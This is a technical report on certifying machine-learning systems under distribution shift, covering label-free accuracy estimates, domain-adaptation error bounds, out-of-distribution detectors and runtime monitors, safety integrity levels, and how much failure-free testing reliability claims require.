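Garg and colleagues proved that labelled old data and unlabelled new data, even in unlimited amounts, are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. The evaluator must also assume enough about the shift to leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their correct answers. No method can therefore work for every shift.

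For example, suppose a program reports a disease whenever a scan shows a certain shadow. In training, half the patients were ill. The shadow appeared on 90% of scans from ill patients and 20% of scans from healthy ones, so the program was right 85% of the time. At a new clinic, only 27% of scans show the shadow.

Under covariate shift, 82% of patients with a shadow are still ill, and reweighting gives an accuracy of 87%. Under label shift, the disease looks the same but has become rarer. The unlabelled scans then imply that 10% of patients are ill, and the accuracy is 81%. The difference is much larger for the patients the program flags, of whom 82% would be ill under covariate shift but only 33% under label shift. Both explanations fit the unlabelled scans perfectly, so someone has to use other evidence, such as local disease records, to find out which one is true.

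An upper limit on the error runs into the same problem. The best-known one, often called the Ben-David bound, comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Leaving out corrections for limited samples, it is:

R_te(f) ≤ R_tr(f) + ½·d(P_tr, P_te) + λ

All three terms on the right can be calculated for model A if A and B are the only models the developer considers.

| Term | Meaning | Value for model A | Needs labels from the new site? |
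|---|---|---|---|
| R_tr(f), source error | The model's error rate on familiar data | 5% | No |
| ½·d, divergence | The largest change, for any pair of candidate models, in how often the two disagree | 50% − 14% = 36 points | No |
| λ, joint error | The lowest total of old and new error rates that any one candidate achieves | 10% + 10% = 20 points, from model B | Yes |

The bound on the model's error rate at the second hospital is 61%, and the true rate is 50%. The proof compares the submitted model with the candidate that has the lowest combined error across the two hospitals. The submitted model can be wrong at the second hospital only where that candidate is wrong or where the two disagree, and the divergence limits how much more often they disagree there than at the first hospital.

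The joint error is the term that cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. Developers usually assume it is small, meaning that some candidate model would do well at both sites. Concept shift can make this assumption false. If two hospitals define sepsis differently, there may be no single model that is accurate at both, however similar their patients look.

The divergence can make the bound uninformative for neural networks. If networks can tell old images from new ones, a flexible enough set of candidates includes pairs of models that agree on every old image and disagree on every new one. Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish X-rays from two hospital systems almost perfectly. In such cases, the divergence is close to 100 percentage points, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. Generalisation bounds for familiar data alone do not include the divergence, but they do not cover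 the shift to new data.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) proposes a tighter alternative. The evaluator trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the submitted model on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The submitted model's error rate on old data, plus the increase in disagreement from old to new data and a correction for sample size, is an upper limit on its error rate on new data. This assumes that the submitted model's disagreement with the critic increases at least as much as its disagreement with the true labels.

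*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that a poorly trained critic makes the limit look tighter and may make it false. For example, if model B were the critic for model A, the limit would be 5% + 36 points = 41%, but A's true error rate is 50%. A better critic would have disagreed with A more often at the second hospital, but without labels the evaluator can't tell that one exists.

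### What a certifier can use the estimates for

Label-free estimates are most useful for deciding which data to label first. A developer with unlabelled scans from 40 hospitals can run ATC and an agreement method on each hospital's scans, then start labelling at the hospitals where the estimates are lowest or the two methods differ most. The developer should also label scans from a random selection of the hospitals with good estimates, because a model would also get a good estimate if it confidently relied on a shortcut that fails at that hospital.

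Estimates can also help detect problems after approval. If the predicted accuracy at a hospital falls from 95% to 85% in a month, staff have a reason to label recent cases and look for a new scanner or a change in patients. A steady estimate is much weaker evidence that accuracy is unchanged, since it would also occur if the model had become confidently wrong.

These methods should not replace a labelled test as grounds for approval. Even the smallest average error in these studies, about 0.3 points, is too large for a requirement such as one failure in 1,000 cases. The methods also did worst on the groups for which certifiers most need reliable figures.

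A small labelled sample can reveal a large mistake in a predicted accuracy. If a method predicts 94% accuracy at a new hospital, the system should misclassify about six of 100 randomly chosen scans. At hospital 4 in the earlier example, where accuracy was 71%, it would misclassify about 29. If an applicant wants to use label-free estimates at many sites, a certifier could require this comparison at several of them first, including sites where the equipment, the patients or the definition of the disease has changed.

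## Is it enough for the system to detect unfamiliar inputs?

A pilot can't use an estimate of average accuracy to judge whether to trust the runway detector on the image it has just received. A runtime monitor, a component that checks a model while it is in use, is meant to make that judgment. One proposal for certification relies on a monitor that flags OOD inputs, so that the system can discard the model's answer and hand control to a person or a simpler fallback. If the monitor caught every unfamiliar input, the system would use the model's answers only on familiar ones. The model's held-out score would then describe its performance in service, and nobody would need to know how it performs on OOD data.

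### When there is nothing to fall back on

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs helps only if the system has a safe alternative to the model. A driver-assistance system can return control to the driver, but a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger has to swerve or stay on course however unfamiliar the input is. Military systems with jammed communications have the same problem, as do cyber defences that must act faster than a person can. Detection therefore becomes less useful as automation increases.

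Some systems have a partial fallback. A car that flags its camera input as unreliable can rely more on radar or lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The car then has fewer sensors to rely on, so its safety depends on how often this happens and whether the sensors fail independently.

Lohn adds that detecting an OOD input reveals little about how the model will behave on it. In a test of five image-recognition networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ten kinds of damage at ten strengths, accuracy mostly declined gradually. Wherever the developer sets the threshold for a yes-or-no flag, the monitor will therefore reject some images that the network could handle or accept some that it can't. Lohn concludes that if the system has to keep using the model's answers on unfamiliar inputs, the certifier has to estimate OOD performance.

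### How researchers score detectors

A detector calculates a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest detectors use the model's own confidence and treat a low top probability as a sign of unfamiliarity. Others measure how far the model's internal features for the input are from those for the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far they are from the average for the nearest class, allowing for how widely the features normally vary. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far they are from those of the most similar training examples.

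Two common measures are AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the AUC used earlier, is here the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. For FPR@95, the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then reports the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Some researchers define FPR@95 the other way round. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

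A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs. If the scores of ID and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 accepts about 20% of OOD inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With an AUROC of 0.78, it accepts about 71%.

OpenOOD is a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods on the same data. It divides the OOD test sets into "near" and "far". For CIFAR-10, the near sets contain photographs of other objects, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. These are some of the AUROCs from 2023:

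| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH (reshapes the network's internal activations) | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH was the best of these four on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, and no method in the benchmark was best in every case. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how hard they were for the detectors, so "near" there means hard to detect, not necessarily similar to ImageNet.

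In these tests, OOD means that the picture belongs to a new class. A runway detector will more often be given pictures of runways in unfamiliar conditions, which is covariate shift. OpenOOD has a "full-spectrum" version that includes pictures with covariate shift but counts them as in-distribution, because a good model should still recognise a blurred dog as a dog. All the methods had difficulty with it. A certifier therefore needs to know whether an OOD detector is supposed to flag blurred images or let them through.

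### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is OOD, and that a detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Of 100,000 inputs, it will sort them as follows:

| | OOD inputs | ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 |
| Accepted | 5 | 94,905 |

Only 1.9% of the alarms are correct. AUROC and FPR@95 don't reflect this, because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are. If a camera takes ten images a second, the 100,000 images cover less than three hours, and the system raises an alarm every two seconds on average.

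Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more OOD inputs through. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99, which is higher than any in the OpenOOD table above. Even so, if the threshold were raised until half of its alarms were real, it would miss half of the OOD inputs.

### Do detectors measure unfamiliarity?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. These detectors rely on a classifier, which learns only what it needs to tell its classes apart. The team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

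Confidence-based detectors treat doubt about the label as a sign of unfamiliarity. A network may assign low confidence to an ordinary ImageNet photograph because the photograph shows several objects, yet assign high confidence to a striped texture that belongs to none of its classes. In tests of 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, confidence-based detectors had an average FPR@95 of more than 60%.

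The usual remedies did not solve the problem. A classifier trained on real examples of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images could not fully separate them, even with the largest network tested. Training a model to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection of most new classes. But it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on inputs from familiar classes under covariate shift, which the model should have handled.

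Another remedy is to model how common each input is in the training data and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues show why this can fail, using an example with a single measurement. The measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for ID inputs and on 2 for OOD inputs, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in the training data. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common in use, an input of 2 is about seven times as likely to be OOD as ID, while an input of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be ID as OOD. A detector cannot learn this difference from the training data alone.

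The argument is strongest for new classes that resemble the classes in the training data. Many detectors do well on far OOD sets, whose inputs are very different from the training data, so an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity can still be useful. The criticism of classifiers also doesn't apply to a monitor that measures an image's brightness directly.

Some developers fit a detector to sample OOD data and check it on other images from the same data set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared this check with a stricter one that holds out the whole OOD data set. They used 11 networks for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the average AUROCs.

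| Detector | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, new OOD data set | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, new OOD data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fitted to any OOD data | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, tuned on OpenOOD's validation set | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Linear score fitted to all the network's final features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On new OOD data, most of the gain from fitting the linear score disappeared for ImageNet, and for CIFAR-100 the fitted detector did worse than the detector that had never used OOD data. Much of what the fitted detector had learned was which familiar classes the sample OOD images resembled, and images in another OOD data set resemble different classes.

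Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss when the score is linear. Let Δ be the displacement of the new OOD data set's average features from those of the familiar data, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the OOD data sets used for fitting. The loss in separation between ID and OOD scores is then:

‖Δ‖·(1 − cos θ)

By this reasoning, a detector fitted to fog and rain could miss a sensor fault that moves the features in another direction. The loss shrank as the team fitted the detector to more OOD data sets, but in both benchmarks some loss remained even with the largest collection. A certifier should therefore ask for detection results on OOD data from a source the developer did not use for fitting.

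Even a detector that correctly identifies unfamiliar data may not identify the data on which the model fails. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. They set a nearest-neighbour detector to flag about 1% of images like those in training. These are the results for the four networks they studied most closely:

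| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much higher viewing angle (114 images) | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged the clean simulated images far more often than the real ones from a similar angle, but the networks classified the clean images more accurately. Across all 50 networks, the share of images the detector accepted correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of the four image sets.

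The flags still gave some indication of which individual images a network would get wrong. On real images from a similar angle, the least accurate of the four networks was right on 52% of flagged images and 76% of the rest. Rejecting the flagged images would have removed 47% of its errors and 23% of its correct answers.

### Monitoring the conditions, the data or the model's errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. An OOD detector can reject unfamiliar inputs that the model would get right and accept familiar inputs that it would get wrong.

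Suppose again that one input in 1,000 is OOD, and that a model is wrong on 30% of OOD inputs and 1% of ID inputs. Over 100,000 inputs, a perfect OOD detector would reduce the number of errors only from 1,029 to 999. The remaining errors may be acceptable if the developer has shown that a 1% error rate is safe.

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the runway detector. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the limits of the approach cone. The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edge detail, and flags values that would be extreme among the training images. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor compares the network's internal values, taken just before the output, with those from correct detections in training.

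The results below are percentages of all 2,212 ordinary test images. "Errors caught by chance" is how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors caught by chance | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 4.1% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
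| OMS | 4.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

On these images, the OOD monitor was hardly better than chance at finding errors, while the OMS monitor was almost twice as good as chance. Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but mostly because they rejected 41% of all images. Among the images they accepted, the failure rate was still 17.7%.

The results were different for artificially degraded images. Under severe noise, the OOD monitor rejected every image and so prevented every error, while the OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disrupted the internal values it depends on. But the OOD monitor also rejected 99.8% of images with mild noise, although the runway detector was right on 68% of them. Under medium frosted blur, the OOD monitor caught only 16% of the errors.

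Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate on degraded images because they expect such images to be rare. They still conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones may reject fewer of them. The experiment's most useful finding is that a monitor can work well against one cause of error and badly against another.

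*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different definition of model scope. An image is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the features that its position estimate has been shown to rely on. A monitor based on this definition could reject a confident answer to a normal-looking image if those features were absent. However, a network can represent the right features and still give a wrong answer, so an evaluator would need to compare the monitor's flags with actual errors.

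### What EASA and Daedalean proposed

EASA studied these questions in 2020 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. Their example was a neural network that finds other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes OOD detection as essential because guarantees about the network's performance hold only if inputs in flight follow the distribution that the developer identified.

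They describe OOD checks as statistical tests that provide evidence, never a definite yes or no. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, too many for most such tests, so the monitor has to reduce it to fewer quantities. The report proposes three sources for these:

- operating parameters, such as altitude, speed, location and time of day
- image-quality measures, such as brightness and contrast, calculated for parts of the image as well as the whole
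- a learned discriminator, such as an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it

If quantities such as brightness and contrast have the wrong distribution, so do the images. But unfamiliar images can have ordinary brightness and contrast, so checking these quantities can miss them. The check can also miss a problem if software corrects the images first, because a dark image that has been brightened may pass the brightness test but still lack detail.

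Cima and colleagues doubt that adding a monitor and a fallback can generally justify the lower standard of assurance for the network that some engineers hope for. The industry standard ASTM F3269-17 describes such a design, in which a trusted monitor switches control from a complex function to a simpler recovery function. Recovery may be the hardest part, since a taxiing aircraft can usually stop safely, but not on a runway. Recognising danger may take a monitor as complex as the network, and switching between the network and the recovery function can itself cause unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failure, and the aircraft would still lack the function the network was meant to provide.

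They therefore treat the OOD detector as a safety monitor that needs a statistical analysis similar to the network's. The network, the OOD detector and the software that tracks the network's detections over time should together receive a high assurance level, and adding an ASTM-style fallback cannot lower it. The developer should also estimate the probability that OOD data will pass undetected.

### When a detector can replace performance testing

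That probability determines how much a certifier needs to know about OOD performance. Suppose that a share p of inputs is OOD, the detector misses a share m of those, and the model fails on a share e of the missed ones. The failure rate from undetected OOD inputs is:

p·m·e ≤ p·m

The upper limit p·m does not depend on how the model performs on OOD data. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector misses 5% of those, the limit is five failures per 100,000 inputs. If the safety requirement allows five such failures, the developer does not need to measure e. If it allows only one, the developer must either improve the detector or show that the model fails on no more than 20% of the missed inputs.

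The evaluation also needs to measure how often the fallback fails. In the same example, the detector hands over control 5,090 times per 100,000 inputs, almost always unnecessarily. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 handovers, it will add about five failures per 100,000 inputs.

Measuring m is easier than measuring OOD accuracy in one respect, because the evaluator needs to know only that an image came from new conditions, not the correct answer for it. But collecting images that represent those conditions takes the same effort. A single miss rate is not enough, since a monitor may catch every noisy image but few blurred ones. p has to come from experience of the conditions in service.

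A detector reduces the need for OOD performance testing most when unfamiliar inputs are rare and easy to recognise, and there is time to switch to a safe fallback. For example, a hospital can read the scanner type from each scan's file and send scans from unapproved scanners to a radiologist. The developer then has to test the check and the referral, but not the model's accuracy on those scanners.

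An aircraft landing without a pilot has much less room for a false alarm or a slow handover in the seconds before touchdown. The developer would have to test the monitor and the fallback, and also test the runway detector in conditions that the monitor might miss. If the monitor uses the network's internal values, the developer would also have to retest the monitor whenever the network is retrained.

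## How much testing would a failure-rate claim need?

The limit of five failures per 100,000 inputs in the monitor example was invented. Engineers normally derive such limits from the harm a failure could do. For the most dangerous failures, the limits are far too low to confirm by testing alone.

### Safety integrity levels

Many safety standards sort functions into grades that correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. Lohn listed the grades used in several industries side by side. DO-178C covers aircraft software, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry.

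| Approximate failures per hour | Aircraft | Cars | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A | | |
| 10⁻⁸ | | D | 4 |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | B and C | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | | A | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | C | | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | D | | |

The top three aircraft figures match the European probability bands that Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, lists for failures of aircraft systems. The IEC 61508 figures match those in Ladkin (2015), *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The car figures are looser, because ISO 26262 sets numerical targets only for random hardware faults and has none for level A. IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown. It runs from one failure in 10 uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

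Aviation's strictest figure allows a failure condition to occur at most once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this comes from dividing an overall target, less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems, among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft.

Carmakers choose a level by rating three things: how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the dangerous situation arises (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (1 to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and lower totals need no level. A potentially fatal fault in a common driving situation is level B if the driver can easily handle it, but level D if nobody can. Removing the driver can therefore raise the requirement for the same fault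 by two levels.

### Can software have a failure probability?

Some standards warn against reading these figures as failure probabilities for software. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, calls finding the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" and rules out basing it on historical data. DO-178C cautions that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they can for random hardware failures. A higher level under DO-178C instead requires a more rigorous development process. Ladkin points out that the figures in IEC 61508 apply to whole safety functions, which always include some hardware.

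The caution has a good reason. Hardware wears out, but a program gives the same answer to the same input every time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, answer that the inputs still arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. Ganesh Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the same idea for learned models in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A model's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

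P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x for which f(x) is wrong

The probability P(x) describes the conditions of use, so the failure rate can change when the aircraft flies somewhere new, even if the model stays the same. A failure-rate claim is therefore incomplete without the distribution it is based on. Pai expects aviation authorities to require numerical targets for learned components as well as a rigorous process.

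Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

### From hours to images

Lohn converted an hourly failure rate into a required accuracy. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. The most lenient rate in the aircraft column is one failure in 1,000 hours, which allows one wrong image in 36 million, or an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The most lenient level for cars is 1,000 times stricter.

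In 2020, the best ImageNet classifiers correctly labelled between 80 and 90 per cent of pictures. That figure is out of date, but the gap between it and the reliability needed for certification was too large for ordinary progress to close. At ten images a second, a classifier that was wrong on one image in 1,000 would still make 36 errors an hour.

However, the comparison assumes that one wrong answer is enough to make the whole system fail. Pai shows how much this assumption matters. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, and the safety analysis allows two per 10,000 taxi operations. The camera takes 12 images in the time available, and the system gives a warning if it finds the sign in at least six. It therefore fails only if it misses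 the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent and each has probability m, then:

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, k)·m^k·(1 − m)^(12−k), for k from 7 to 12

With m = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 failures per 10,000 operations, and the rate reaches the limit of two per 10,000 at m = 0.124. A detector that is right on 90% of images could therefore be part of a system that works 99.99% of the time.

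The misses are not independent, because the 12 images show the same sign in the same weather. Suppose that one taxi operation in 1,000 takes place in fog so thick that the detector misses the sign in 80% of images. The average miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.07%, but the system fails in 98% of the foggy operations. This raises the overall failure rate to about ten per 10,000 operations, five times the limit.

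Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption does not hold. He uses it only to set the requirement and says the developer must then verify the system on realistically correlated data. By his calculation, 26,393 independent samples would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a larger error. His requirements do not yet cover false alarms or abnormal inputs.

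### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a tester who sees no failures can reject that value of p. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore the value that solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

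| Claimed failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they note that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. They also examined models that extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. For one real program, one such model implied that finding the last bug that mattered would take 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes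 that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

The same arithmetic applies to cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because about 96 deaths would have to occur first. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the reported human rate.

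A large fleet in commercial service can cover such distances, but only after someone has approved it. The miles also count only for the version that drove them, because a retrained model may behave differently.

Testers can run a neural network on recorded images much faster than an aircraft could fly past the same scenes. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 hours at ten images a second would take 108 million images without an error. Finding that many independent images with correct labels is harder than processing them, because successive frames of a landing are nearly identical. If the runway detector had worked perfectly on all 79 of its test runways, testers could conclude only that it fails at fewer than about 4% of similar runways, however many images of each runway they used.

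The trials must also take place under the same conditions as future use. Ladkin gives two examples. Some software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occurs now and then in a new application, the software will keep failing there despite a perfect record. In the second example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals, but the program soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. Neither program had learned anything from data, so test records have this weakness even without machine learning.

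### Why unfamiliar conditions dominate

Suppose that a system fails once in a million uses on ID inputs and once in 1,000 on OOD inputs, and that 1% of its inputs are OOD. Its overall failure rate is:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 11 in a million

About ten of those 11 failures come from OOD inputs. A held-out test would estimate a rate of one in a million, however large it was. Eliminating every ID failure would reduce the total only from 11 to ten, while halving the OOD failure rate would reduce it to six. The share of OOD inputs matters just as much. If it were 5% instead of 1%, the total would be 51 in a million.

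OOD trials are harder to collect than ID trials, but testers need far fewer of them. Showing that the ID failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million failure-free trials, while showing that the OOD rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000.

### Failure rates for each degree of unfamiliarity

Lohn proposes tolerable failure rates for several degrees of unfamiliarity, from "in-distribution" through "near-distribution" and "somewhat OOD" to "very far OOD". Certifiers would estimate how often each degree occurs in service and require a matching level of performance. This approach only makes sense if performance declines gradually as inputs become less familiar. Lohn experimented with damaged ImageNet pictures to test this.

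Lohn tested unmodified versions of five standard networks, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception v3, Xception and ResNet-50. The damage to the images included three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening and blocks that hid part of the picture. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, but the curves had different shapes. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell steadily and then levelled off well above chance. Many small blocks reduced accuracy more than one large block that hid about the same area. The two VGG networks were comparatively robust to changes in brightness, while Inception and Xception were more robust to noise. A single "distance" from the training data would therefore correspond to different losses in accuracy for different networks.

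Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, an early speech-recognition system. It got 5% of words wrong in clear recordings of people reading aloud, 23% with Indian accents and 43% with simulated background noise. Human listeners got 6%, 22% and 31% wrong. The training data may have included similar accents and noise, so these were not necessarily OOD tests.

The evidence for gradual decline is weaker than the smooth curves make it look. Each curve is an average over 1,000 pictures, and it could fall smoothly even if the answer for each picture switched suddenly from right to wrong. The curves therefore don't show whether performance would decline gradually during a single approach, which is what a pilot would experience. The experiment also measured losses of whole percentage points. Even if a network made no errors on 1,000 pictures, we could conclude only that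 its failure rate was below about 0.3%.

A worked example shows how the proposal might operate. Suppose that a system may fail ten times in a million uses, and the certifier divides this allowance equally among four degrees of unfamiliarity:

| Degree | Share of use | Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 99% | 2.5 in a million | 1.2 million |
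| Near | 0.9% | 2.8 in 10,000 | 10,800 |
| Somewhat OOD | 0.09% | 2.8 in 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Far OOD | 0.01% | 2.5 in 100 | 120 |

The test on each line has a 5% chance of passing a system that just exceeds that line's limit, so a certifier who wants 95% confidence in the total would need more trials.

The first two columns are the weak points. Somebody has to decide which degree an image belongs to, and the usual distance measures give results that depend on the features they use. They can also be a poor guide to accuracy, as in the radar study by Rainey and colleagues. Lohn suspects that certifiers may have to use qualitative grades, as carmakers do for severity and control. These are easier to agree on, but a grade that mixed fog with sensor noise would hide how much worse the runway detector performs with noise than with fog. Setting a requirement for each named condition would be safer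 than setting one for each distance.

The frequency of each condition may also be unknown. By the rule of three, a condition that has never occurred in 30,000 recorded flights could still occur once in 10,000. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) partly addresses this problem for conventional systems in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which has an appendix of accepted probabilities for environmental factors, flight conditions and other events. A similar list for landing cameras could cover low sun, wet runways and dirty lenses, but not conditions that nobody has thought of.

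### Redundancy and its limits

The most common reply to these figures is that a system can be more reliable than its parts. Lohn notes that carmakers can build a level D function from two independent level B components. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect for three programs that vote on each answer. If each program fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of a system failure in any hour could be as high as about 1%.

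The best-known test of independence, by Knight and Leveson, compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that although such experiments can reveal dependence, they can never prove that failures are independent at very low failure rates. Two programs might each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. That joint rate is about 1,000 times what it would be if the failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

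Unfamiliar conditions can cause joint failures. Suppose that two runway detectors each fail on one image in 1,000 in clear air and on half of all images in fog, and that 1% of images are foggy. Each fails on about 0.6% of images overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, they fail together on about 2,500 images in a million, compared with about 36 if their failures were independent overall. Adding a second network trained on the same images does little to prevent these joint failures. Adding radar or a satellite position helps more, because fog affects it less.

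### When a safety net can remove every error

Testing can avoid confidence bounds if the list of inputs is finite and the right answer to each is known. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used this approach for simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The full set of rules is a table too large for current aircraft computers, so they trained small neural networks to reproduce it. They ran the networks on every entry and stored each error in a separate list. In use, the system checks that list first and uses the network only if the input is not on it.

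On average, the networks alone matched 99.65% of the table's entries for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. With the list of corrections, both systems matched every entry. They needed about 5 and 223 mebibytes of memory, while a purely table-based version would need at least 4,096.

The guarantee holds only at the points listed in the table. Real positions and speeds fall between them, so the system rounds each one to the nearest entry. The guarantee covers agreement with the table, but not whether the table gives the best advice or whether the sensors are correct. A runway detector can't use the same method, because nobody can list every possible camera image.

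### Limits on use

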